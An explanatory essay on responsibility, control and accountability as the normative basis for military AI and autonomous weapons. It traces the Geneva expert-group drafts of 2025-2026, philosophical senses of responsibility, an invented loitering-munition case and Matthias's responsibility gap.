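# Responsibility, control and accountability as a normative foundation for military AI and autonomous weapons

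## What do responsibility, control and accountability mean, and what would a foundation have to do?

Governments, armed forces, campaigners and philosophers most often judge artificial intelligence in war by responsibility, control and accountability. By these standards, a weapon or a targeting program is acceptable if a human stays responsible for what happens, keeps control over it and has to answer for the result. These ideas are much older than AI and come from moral philosophy, criminal law and public administration, where people worked them out for ship's captains, defendants and officials. Each has more than one meaning, so a commander can be responsible for a death in one sense without being to blame for it.

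Governments have argued about autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026, the treaty's review conference gave a group of government experts two more years to work on an instrument, as the news outlet Anews reported, but did not settle whether it will be legally binding.

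### Weapons, software and the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further human action. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes how these weapons work. Sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radar reflection, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description of a kind of object. So the person who launches the weapon does not choose the specific object it will hit, and probably will not know which object that will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

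A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. Landmines meet it, as do some guns that defend warships against incoming missiles and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find a target to attack. A missile that steers itself towards a target chosen by a person does not. Armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator watching, though the ICRC sees these limits on their use loosening.

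A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action, which a human then approves or rejects. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) separates three jobs it may do: organising data from many sensors, predicting likely events, and recommending what to do. The line between such software and an autonomous weapon depends on where the last necessary human act falls, not on how much thought people give the decision. A staff may spend a week planning the launch of an autonomous weapon, while an officer using a decision-support system may approve a proposed target in a few seconds.

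People usually describe the human's position in relation to a decision-making "loop". A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop can only veto, often within a short time, and a human off the loop takes no part once the system is running. Writers disagree about which of these systems count as "autonomous". Bode uses the term only for systems with the human off the loop, while the ICRC also includes weapons whose operator could intervene, since they will fire if the operator does nothing. The wider usage is better here because it distinguishes being able to veto an attack from deciding to carry it out.

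### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, lays three duties on the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack.

The duty of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object counts as a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, while a hotel qualifies only when, for example, troops are sleeping in it. An attacker in doubt about an object that normally serves civilians must presume that it is civilian.

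The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the attacker should expect incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Compliance depends on what the attacker should have expected beforehand, so a strike can be unlawful even if by luck it kills no civilians, and civilian deaths do not by themselves make a strike unlawful.

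Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and call off or halt an attack once it turns out that the target is not lawful or that civilians would suffer excessive harm.

The ICRC argues that all of these duties require human judgement about a particular context, and that the user of an autonomous weapon has to make that judgement before activation because nobody has to make one afterwards. The user must therefore be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out would comply with these duties, over the whole area and period of use and allowing for foreseeable changes. States disagree about when an "attack" with such a weapon begins, so this is not settled law, though it follows quite naturally from the definition of the weapon.

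### A bus, two hours and a strip of road

An invented case makes the later distinctions easier to see. An enemy unit has requisitioned a city bus to carry soldiers to the front. At 13.30 a surveillance drone films soldiers climbing out of it. The commander on the other side wants to stop the traffic, and her intelligence officer tells her, correctly, that civilians no longer use the road. At 14.00 she launches a loitering munition with these settings:

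- **Target profile:** a vehicle eleven to thirteen metres long, with a hot engine at the rear, moving along a road.
- **Search area:** a strip four kilometres long and two wide, around the road to the front.
- **Time window:** two hours, after which the munition destroys itself.

Nobody has to approve the strike, and nobody can call it off because there is no link to the munition. At 14.50 the soldiers give the bus back to its driver, who begins to take residents out of a nearby village. At 15.20 the bus enters the strip. The readings match the profile, the munition dives, and the driver and eight passengers die. Nothing malfunctioned, but the bus had changed from a military objective to a civilian object since the commander last had news of it.

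The case adapts an example from the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), in which a civilian bus carries military personnel for a time and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The times, distances and people are invented. The ICRC uses the example to argue that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, whose status does not change quickly. A lawyer who followed the ICRC's reading of the law would press the commander mainly on whether she should have foreseen that the bus might return to civilian use.

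### The senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four meanings of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of those aboard (role-responsibility). He drank, and was responsible for the loss of the ship (causal responsibility). Doctors thought him responsible for his actions (capacity-responsibility). Courts found him legally responsible, and he is morally responsible for the deaths (legal and moral liability-responsibility). The captain maintained that winter storms were responsible, which they can be only in the causal sense.

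*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts this scheme to machine-learning systems and attaches conditions to each sense. It suggests that something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the outcome. By that test, the munition, the commander, the engineer who wrote the profile-matching software and the driver who chose that road all helped to cause the deaths on the bus. Causal responsibility is easy to find and doesn't single anyone out. It is necessary for legal liability and for moral responsibility, but far from sufficient for either.

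Role-responsibility is forward-looking and consists of the tasks and duties attached to a position. Before the launch, the commander had a duty to verify her targets, and the engineer may have had a duty to test how often the profile matched ordinary traffic. Porter and colleagues hold that such a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and compatible with the person's other duties. A promise that humans will "remain responsible" may mean only that somebody will hold such duties, which does not guarantee that anyone will be at fault when things go wrong.

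Legal liability concerns past harm and whom the law may punish or make pay for it. Criminal liability normally requires a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Negligence in civil law requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the duty's scope. Some liability requires no personal fault. For example, an employer may have to pay for a wrong committed by an employee.

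Moral responsibility also looks backward. Porter and colleagues hold a person morally responsible for an outcome only if she was a cause of it, could in practice have chosen not to be, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires a failure to meet a moral duty or a standard of care for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* illustrates why causing an outcome is not enough with the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. The commander is harder to excuse because she knew she was setting off an explosion, although she did not know whom it would kill.

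Capacity-responsibility underlies the moral sense and most of the legal one. Hart used the term for the ability to understand what law or morality requires, reason about it, and act on the conclusion. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks that Hart and others focused too much on blame and too little on the more basic ability to answer for oneself by offering a justification or an excuse. Someone justifies an act by giving good reasons for it, and excuses it by conceding that the reasons were not good enough while giving good reasons for the fear or confusion behind it. On this account, even a detailed log file recovered from the munition would not be an answer, because it would explain what caused the dive without justifying or excusing it.

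"Responsible" can also be a compliment. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm caused by teams of soldiers and AI systems, lists this sense as "virtue responsibility", meaning the trustworthiness of a person or organisation. Boxer points out that the opposite of this is "irresponsible", whereas the opposite of having a responsibility is merely not having one. Phrases like "responsible AI" often use the word as a compliment, and a reader can easily mistake them for a statement about who will bear the blame.

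The terms "forward-looking" and "backward-looking" can also describe justifications for blame, which can cause confusion. Some philosophers, including Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart, justified blame itself by its future effects, because it leads the people blamed and others to behave better. On such a theory, it might be right to punish the commander, whether or not she deserved it, because doing so would make the next commander choose a shorter time window. Critics have objected that the same reasoning could justify blaming people known to be innocent. Anyone who demands that "someone must be responsible" for a machine's strike should say whether they want to blame someone who deserves it or to improve how people behave in future.

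### Being answerable, and to whom

Later philosophers distinguished several kinds of moral responsibility. Gary Watson separated attributability from accountability. An act is attributable to a person when it expresses that person's values. A person is accountable when others may fairly demand better conduct and blame or sanction the person if they don't get it. David Shoemaker added answerability, which concerns the person's judgement about what they had reason to do.

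In the case of the bus, one of these could apply without another. If the commander had not cared who used the road, the launch would reveal that indifference, and it would be attributable to her in the fullest sense. If she had weighed the risk and got it wrong, she could still properly be asked why she chose two hours and not twenty minutes. She might have a decent answer, and then she would be answerable without deserving blame. Writers use these terms differently, though. Porter and colleagues call an act attributable when the agent had control and knowledge, and they do not mention values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers known as attributionists deny that accountability requires anything beyond attributability.

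Scholars of government mean something else by accountability. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum: the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament or a military board of inquiry. Accountability in this sense depends on whether a commander is questioned and judged, not on whether she is guilty, so a board that clears her has still held her to account. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a good quality that people ascribe to officials or organisations and that an army can claim even if it lacks the mechanism.

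In war, the forum is hard to identify. Reed's *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems) draws on Anthony Duff's account of criminal law, in which a person answers for what they did to another because both belong to the same community, typically a state. The commander and the bus passengers, however, belong to communities that are fighting each other. Reed considers the accountability of individual agents, accountability through investigation and weapons review, and the accountability of the politicians who make the rules, and finds gaps in all three. She proposes "imputed" accountability, which holds a person or institution accountable for a violation they may not have committed. She grants that a credible mechanism for this would be very hard to build. Imputed accountability would also weaken the link between answering for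 a death and having helped cause it, and that link is what makes accountability seem fair.

### Intervening and setting limits

Control has two meanings in these debates. It can mean physical intervention, where someone watches the system as it runs and can redirect or stop it. It can also mean setting limits in advance on what the weapon may strike, where, for how long and in what surroundings. The commander had no control of the first kind over her munition and a fair amount of the second.

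Intervention can deal with events that nobody predicted, but only if a person sees them, understands them and has time to act. A video link would have saved the passengers if an operator had recognised villagers through the windows. Advance limits need no one's attention at the critical moment, but they depend on the foresight of whoever set them. A twenty-minute time limit would have expired before the soldiers gave the bus back, and a target profile restricted to tanks would have excluded the bus.

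The ICRC recommends both strict limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and effective supervision with the ability to deactivate the weapon. It includes supervision because the legal duty to cancel an attack continues after launch, and instructions given in advance cannot fulfil that duty alone. Others would accept either limits or supervision, depending on the weapon. Theories of "meaningful human control", the demand that human involvement be more than formal, are attempts to specify how much of each is enough. Without such a theory, people who agree that a commander must keep control can still disagree about whether she had it.

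### The person behind the words

Responsibility, control and accountability share a picture of the agent. Its core is that we are answerable for our actions because we can grasp the considerations that bear on them and direct our own behaviour, an idea that Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces through Hart to Aristotle. The full picture is of a person who knows what they are doing, intends it, causes it and could have done otherwise.

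Taken strictly, the picture is too narrow even for ordinary life. Hart's captain did not intend to sink his ship. Negligence is a failure to foresee what one should have foreseen, and courts punish people for it and philosophers blame them for it. The causal element is also too narrow. Christopher Kutz considered the Allied raid that destroyed Dresden. It used far more bombers than the task required, so each pilot could plausibly say that his own bombs made no difference. Kutz concluded that we should judge the pilots by the shared intentions with which they took part.

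Whether responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise has been in dispute since 1969, when Harry Frankfurt imagined a man called Jones who decides by himself to do something. Unknown to Jones, a second man is ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible because he acted on his own reasons. Critics reply that the example either assumes determinism, which is part of what is in dispute, or leaves Jones some alternative after all. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza sided with Frankfurt and replaced the ability to do otherwise with "guidance control", which requires that the process leading to the action be the agent's own and be capable of responding to reasons. On their account, an officer who approves a strike that a colleague would have approved anyway can still be responsible if she could have responded to reasons against it and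 the decision process was her own.

A fair version of the picture is therefore looser. It requires that the person knew or should have known, intended the harm or took the risk of it, contributed to it, and acted through a process that reasons could affect. Critics who refute only the strict version have not shown much. But the looser version still separates the human from the instrument and assumes that a choice can be located in a particular person at a particular time. Bode rejects that separation and holds that when people work with AI, the capacity to decide and act arises from the interaction itself.

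### Four tests for a foundation

Calling the three concepts a foundation means claiming that rules about military AI can be based on them. Four working tests are useful for judging this claim. They are not an established standard, no treaty adopts them, and someone might reasonably weigh them differently.

1. The foundation's assumptions are true of the people and machines to which we apply it.
2. It settles real cases.
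3. An empty formality cannot satisfy it.
4. It captures what is wrong with the uses it condemns.

The assumptions behind a norm about what people can do must be true, even though people breaking a norm does not refute it. Drunk drivers, for example, do not refute the rule against drunk driving. But a rule is at fault if it presupposes abilities people do not have, such as when it relies on an operator's judgement and operators in that position cannot exercise judgement. Porter and colleagues give the example of expecting a driver to take over a self-driving car in an instant.

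To settle cases, a standard only has to rule out something that somebody wants to do and lead people who agree on the facts of a case like the bus to the same verdict most of the time. It fails if one person says the commander had control because she chose the settings, another says she lacked it because nobody could recall the munition, and the concept of control gives them no way to decide who is right. It doesn't have to settle every case mechanically. The law of war is workable even though "excessive" harm is vague too.

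Human control can become a formality. In a variation of this case, a duty officer receives a request at 15.19 to confirm the strike. He has no picture of the vehicle, and he presses the key, as he always does. A human is now in the loop, but the passengers still die. Bode warns that a human placed at the end of such a process may be ornamental. A sound standard has to distinguish this officer from one who could look at the target, question the strike and refuse it.

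The last test is the hardest to apply, because people disagree about what was wrong with the strike on the bus. The wrong may be that civilians died, that the commander exposed them to too great a risk, or that no human considered them before the munition killed them. Suppose the commander had instead aimed a gun at the bus herself, knowing who was aboard. She would have had complete control and clear responsibility, and a court could have tried her, but the act would have been worse. Defenders of the three concepts can answer that they consider control and responsibility necessary but not sufficient for killing to be acceptable, and leave the other conditions to humanitarian law. This is reasonable, but they must still explain what the absence of a responsible human adds to the wrong when the same nine people are dead.

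## What do states and armed forces promise when they use these words?

Governments on all sides of the Geneva talks say that humans must stay responsible for autonomous weapons and keep some form of control over them. In September 2026 the expert group put this into a text that 128 countries accepted (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Russia and the United States, which oppose a binding treaty, joined the consensus alongside Austria and Switzerland, which want one. This agreement might mean that states have settled what the commander who launched the munition at the bus owed to the people on that road, or it might mean that they found wording each could interpret in its own way.

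### Meaningful, appropriate, responsible

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It wanted such control over each attack, and it chose the word "meaningful" so that merely pressing a button when prompted by a computer would not count.

The US Department of Defense had chosen different words a few months earlier, in the January 2023 revision of its 2012 Directive 3000.09 (cited in Sari 2026). The directive requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers design, development, testing and use (Scharre 2023).

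The two phrases differ in meaning as well as tone. Judgement is something a person does, while control is a relation between a person and a weapon, so an officer can judge a situation carefully and still be unable to affect what the weapon does next. "Meaningful" suggests a minimum that every weapon must meet, whereas "appropriate" lets the department itself decide how much is enough. The US government regards that flexibility as a merit. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the West Point military academy, illustrates the American view by noting that a defensive system against drones may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city.

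In 2019 the Geneva expert group adopted eleven Guiding Principles, which the United States helped to draft. The group avoided the dispute over control by using the term "human-machine interaction", and it affirmed that humans retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

Armed forces meanwhile adopted broader principles that cover logistics and intelligence software as well as weapons. The US Department of Defense announced in 2020 that its AI would be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In 2021 NATO adopted the principles of lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability and bias mitigation, and it kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. "Traceable" means roughly that people can understand and audit how a system was built and how it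 reached a result. "Governable" means roughly that they can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. These principles are policies, and no outside body enforces them.

States have tried to spread similar commitments through a series of international summits on responsible military AI. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending, but not the United States or China, endorsed a declaration that affirmed human responsibility and clear chains of command.

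### What the December 2025 draft required

The Geneva drafts combined the campaigners' word, "control", with the American one, "judgement". Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a November 2024 draft that treated human control and judgement as essential. By the end of 2025 the phrase had become "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

It appears in the third part, or "Box III", of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft of 18 December by the group of governmental experts (GGE). Such judgement and control "is needed", according to Box III, to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. States should ensure it through measures that include these five:

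- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations.
- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
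- People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only "military objects".

The commander in the bus case largely satisfies this list. She assessed the target and fixed the target type, search area and duration. Her munition could strike only once and could not change its own settings. Nobody could recall it, but it would have destroyed itself after two hours, which is enough because the list joins the two options with "and/or".

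Only the last measure might prohibit what she did. It uses the term "military objects" instead of the usual legal term, "military objectives". The ICRC cites this clause as an earlier version of its proposed limit to objects that are military by nature, which would exclude a bus. A government that preferred a looser reading could reply that the bus was a military object when she launched because it was full of soldiers. The wording allows either reading, so whether she complied depends on which one is used.

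Under Box V of the same draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" for their decisions, since neither responsibility nor accountability can pass to a machine. But the fact that a munition cannot be held accountable for the deaths on the bus does not establish that some person can be.

The rest of Box V sets out more practical measures. States must ensure individual accountability, partly by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. They must take steps to prevent and suppress violations, and have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken humanitarian law. They should also provide understandable interfaces, instructions, and training in what the weapon can and cannot do.

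The draft mostly uses "must" for duties that states already have under international law and "should" for most of what would be new. It provides for what Bovens calls a forum, but the forum is internal, so the armed force that launched the munition would investigate the strike.

Campaigners and the US government disagree about how the two boxes relate. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. According to the Lieber Institute article, the US government argues that accountability rests with commanders, operators and those who design or approve a system, and that too much attention to technical control over machines can obscure this.

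For the campaigners, accountability depends on what a person could see and do, while the United States treats it first as an assignment of duties that holds whatever the machine does. If the duty officer confirms a strike on the bus without a picture of it, the American approach can hold him to account because he held the post. The campaigners would object that he lacked the information to explain his decision, and that assigning him the duty would protect the people who put him there. Assigning duties is still useful because people then know in advance what they will have to explain, but it does not give them the means to carry out those duties.

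### The order of three words

The draft that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated in July 2026 added a requirement to the December version that the weapons' functioning be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC counted this requirement among the essential provisions. It also noted that the July version had dropped the limit to objects that are military by nature.

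The last session began on 31 August. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the meeting on 1 September, Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form. By then the chair had proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", and Human Rights Watch asked for "human" to apply to both nouns.

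The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an unofficial speech-recognition transcript of the debate that followed. Its wording is unreliable in places, but the positions are clear enough.

Israel supported the new word order because the old one could lead people to think that it required continuous human control over a running weapon. Britain supported it because lawful use may require other controls besides human mechanisms. Pakistan objected that if only judgement is called human, a reader may conclude that a machine can control itself. It pointed out that people carry out all the measures in question, since they draw the boundary, set the time limit and decide what the target profile contains.

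A second dispute concerned the chair's new wording that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine", from the anticipated effects, that the use would comply with humanitarian law. The commander in the bus case made such a determination at 14.00. Pakistan warned that a state could satisfy the wording with a prediction made in good faith, regardless of whether it could restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway made a similar point, noting that the duty of constant care in existing law can require an attacker to reassess when circumstances change. It wanted people to remain able to act on that reassessment.

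Singapore and Finland doubted that constant human control was workable. Singapore argued that an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond, so a human could not meaningfully intervene while it runs. It also argued that demanding constant control would contradict the idea of autonomy. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack.

Norway replied that it was not asking for constant control, only that someone be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires one. This answers most of the objection. The law will seldom require a second judgement for an interceptor that flies for a few seconds, but it may well require one for a munition that circles over a road for two hours, and the commander had no link to the munition through which to act on it.

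Delegations also disagreed about whether the practical measures were requirements. The ICRC insisted that all of them were necessary and noted that they were already very general, with no maximum area or duration. Israel and Canada treated them as examples from which a state could choose according to circumstances. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional.

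A state's support for the words may reveal little about which limits it would accept, as China's position shows. Its delegate called human control the core of the provision and backed the original order. He then asked the group to remove the references to the scale, duration and area of an operation, and objected to the word "responsible" as subjective. Counting only the states that favoured "human judgement and control" would have placed China near the ICRC, which thought those limits indispensable. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* similarly finds that China's commitment to human control leaves ample room for interpretation.

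The United States had approached the same text from the opposite position. In March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute, its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Pakistan later objected that care is a standard of conduct, whereas capacity is an ability to act. The commander may have taken every care before launch, but at 15.20 she could do nothing. By September the American delegation was willing to speak of people giving effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon.

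### What the adopted text kept

On 4 September the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the group adopted its report early the next day. He summarised the result the following week at a preparatory meeting, whose transcript the UN lists as *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text keeps a description of the weapons, some prohibitions, a requirement of control and human judgement, and measures on responsibility, accountability and reducing risk at various stages of the life cycle.

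Human Rights Watch listed what had gone, and named Russia and the United States among the states that had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. France added further omissions at the preparatory meeting. Their accounts, together with the earlier drafts, give this comparison:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main phrase | human judgement and control | human judgement and control | control and human judgement |
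| Ethical considerations | included | included | dropped |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | absent | included | dropped |
| References to design and development | included | included | dropped |
| Manufacture, acquisition and transfer | included | included | dropped |
| Limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters | included | included | dropped |

In a United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair explained why he removed the provision on manufacture and transfer. Some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had.

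He made a subtler change to the requirement that people understand the weapons. Because understanding is difficult to ensure, the revised draft required only that the weapons' use and effects can be understood. This matters for accountability because a manual can make a weapon understandable even if the officer on duty has not understood it.

The same revision still contained terms that some delegations rejected as foreign to humanitarian law, apparently including predictability and the three that went with it. These terms were gone by the next night. Yet "traceable" and "reliable" had been among the Pentagon's own principles since 2020, and the American directive covers design and development at length, so the American objection can hardly be to the properties themselves. In September, the American delegates stressed that the text should state legal principles accurately and clearly mark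 anything that was not one. A government can sincerely want reliable weapons and still refuse to let other governments hold it to a standard of reliability. The promise is then real as a statement of policy, but outsiders have nothing to invoke if the policy changes.

The scope of the adopted text is open to two readings. Human Rights Watch reports that it narrowed from all international law to humanitarian law only. The chair described the standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict", wording that the United States had suggested during the session. Norway had understood this wording to include human rights law wherever it applies in war. If the chair's summary follows the text, its scope now depends on which law applies in armed conflict, and states disagree about that too.

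### No new standard, in two senses

According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated shortly before the adoption that it was joining the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control. It took "must" throughout the text to express only the obligations that each state already had. This qualification has practical effect because Türkiye has not joined the 1977 protocol that sets out many of the rules on attacks.

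The ICRC also says it is asking for nothing new. Its delegate told the September meeting that existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, by anticipating, directing and limiting them, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. The ICRC concludes that the practical measures are compulsory, because nobody could meet that requirement without them. Türkiye and the ICRC therefore agree that the words add no new standard, but disagree about how demanding the existing one is. Israel went further than Türkiye and denied that humanitarian law requires a human determination at all, so long as the use of the weapon complies with the law.

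Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for compliance with humanitarian law, and that states should decide its specific forms and methods. He saw no convincing argument for further prohibitions. A promise of human control on these terms is very hard to break, because the state that makes it also decides what would fulfil it.

Human Rights Watch complained about the cuts to the adopted text but credits it with affirming that "human control and judgment" are required for compliance with the law. In its reading, "human" applies to both nouns, as it had asked on 1 September. The American delegation, in praising the outcome, spoke of "control and human judgment", which applies "human" only to judgment. *How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons*, published by the Lieber Institute, found that the report does little more than restate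 existing law, but saw value in the process.

No state in these debates argued that a machine can bear legal obligations, and the delegations that wanted the strongest wording, such as Norway and Pakistan, accepted that control need not be constant or direct. States also agree that nobody may use a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. They disagree about what is required of the commander from about 14.00, when she launches. On Israel's reading, she needed only to use the munition lawfully, and measures taken beforehand could be enough for that. Norway's reading may have required her to have a way to act when the facts changed. Both governments could cite the same sentence about control and human judgement, so the agreed wording does not settle cases like the bus. The more specific limits that states removed or disputed would have settled some of them.

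### The same vocabulary in a contract

Companies that supply AI to armed forces now write similar language into commercial agreements. In early 2026 Anthropic, an American developer, wanted its contract with the US Department of Defense to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Lieber Institute recounts that the department resisted these restrictions and insisted on access for "any lawful use". OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, then reached an agreement with the department that referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

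OpenAI's clause, as the company published it, barred its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The clause's strength therefore depends on those rules. Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate levels of human judgement but bans no class of autonomous weapon, and the department can amend it. Anthropic also wanted limits on autonomous weapons, but its proposed term would have excluded a kind of use regardless of department policy.

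Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the exclusion by saying that current frontier models were not reliable enough for weapons of this kind. A standard of lawful use does not directly address this concern, because humanitarian law sets no acceptable error rate for weapons. The department's argument also has merit. Unlike a supplier, an elected government answers to voters and courts for how it fights, so it is odd for a supplier to decide which lawful operations an army may conduct. Anyone who accepts this argument would still have to look for the limits in law or public policy, which currently contain only the word "appropriate" or nothing specific.

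### Why diplomats leave terms open

States may choose vague wording deliberately. The Geneva convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a text, and the states most able to build autonomous weapons are among those most wary of precise limits. South Korea told the preparatory meeting that rules would be practical and effective only if all the major states took part in the process. A strict text would not change the weapons of Russia, China and the United States if they rejected it.

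Weapons also differ too much for one formula to suit them all. A time limit that suits a munition over a village would make no sense for a gun that protects a ship from missiles. France and Portugal reminded other delegations that they were not writing a treaty, and France suggested that later work could refine the elements. Ukraine, which is fighting a war in which such weapons are important, observed that leaving control and judgement undefined "can be a deliberate strategy". It added that states adopting this strategy should recognise that some actors could use the lack of a definition to act against the spirit of humanitarian law.

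Defenders of open terms can also point out that the law of war has always used them, as it does with "excessive" harm. But such terms work tolerably well because people outside the armed force concerned have helped define them. Ukraine cited the standard of the reasonable military commander, which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed by judging cases. No comparable outside body yet interprets "control" or "human judgement". India and the United States have proposed that states exchange information about how they apply the rules, which might slowly produce shared expectations. However, the exchanges would be voluntary under the American proposal, and Russia would leave methods to each state.

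It is easy to defend leaving open how much control a particular weapon needs, but harder to justify leaving open whether anyone must be able to act after launch. That is the question the delegations disagreed on, and a state that wants to field a munition with no communications link and a long search time needs the answer before it builds one.

### Two more years

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including a majority of the convention's parties (70 of 128). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

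Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The conference settled on "develop", its Swiss president told reporters (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*), and gave the expert group two years. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the group may recommend the legal form of the result, including a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call for a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people.

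The word "develop" in the mandate let governments with incompatible aims accept the same sentence, as "control and human judgement" had in September. Austria had argued at the preparatory meeting that more discussion would not resolve what the experts had left open in their final week, and that only work towards a definite outcome would. The United States thought the experts just needed more time, and asked for subgroups on legal and technical questions. The group now has that time, but any member can still withhold consensus on what it produces.

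## Does an autonomous weapon leave nobody responsible for a wrongful killing?

The governments in Geneva agree that responsibility for a killing cannot pass to a machine, and they mostly assume that it therefore stays with a person. Two philosophers had challenged that assumption years before the talks began, arguing that a machine can become independent enough to relieve the people behind it of responsibility while remaining unable to bear any itself. This would leave a responsibility gap, in which someone ought to be responsible for the harm but nobody meets the conditions. Convicting the commander would not settle this moral question, because a court can hold someone liable who does not deserve blame.

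### Machines that learn in use

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is mostly about civilian machines such as lifts and robot pets. Matthias holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. This causes little trouble with ordinary machines, because the manual describes what the machine will do. An operator who uses the machine as described takes over control, and with it responsibility, from the manufacturer. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

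Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower and one day leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own parameters since it left the factory. Better programming would not have removed the problem either, since a system that learns by trial and error must sometimes err. His argument runs as follows:

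1. We can justly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough knowledge of its behaviour and control over it.
2. Nobody has enough knowledge of, or control over, some actions of machines that go on learning in use.
3. So we cannot justly hold anyone responsible for those actions.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
5. So morality and law must find some way to deal with the gap.

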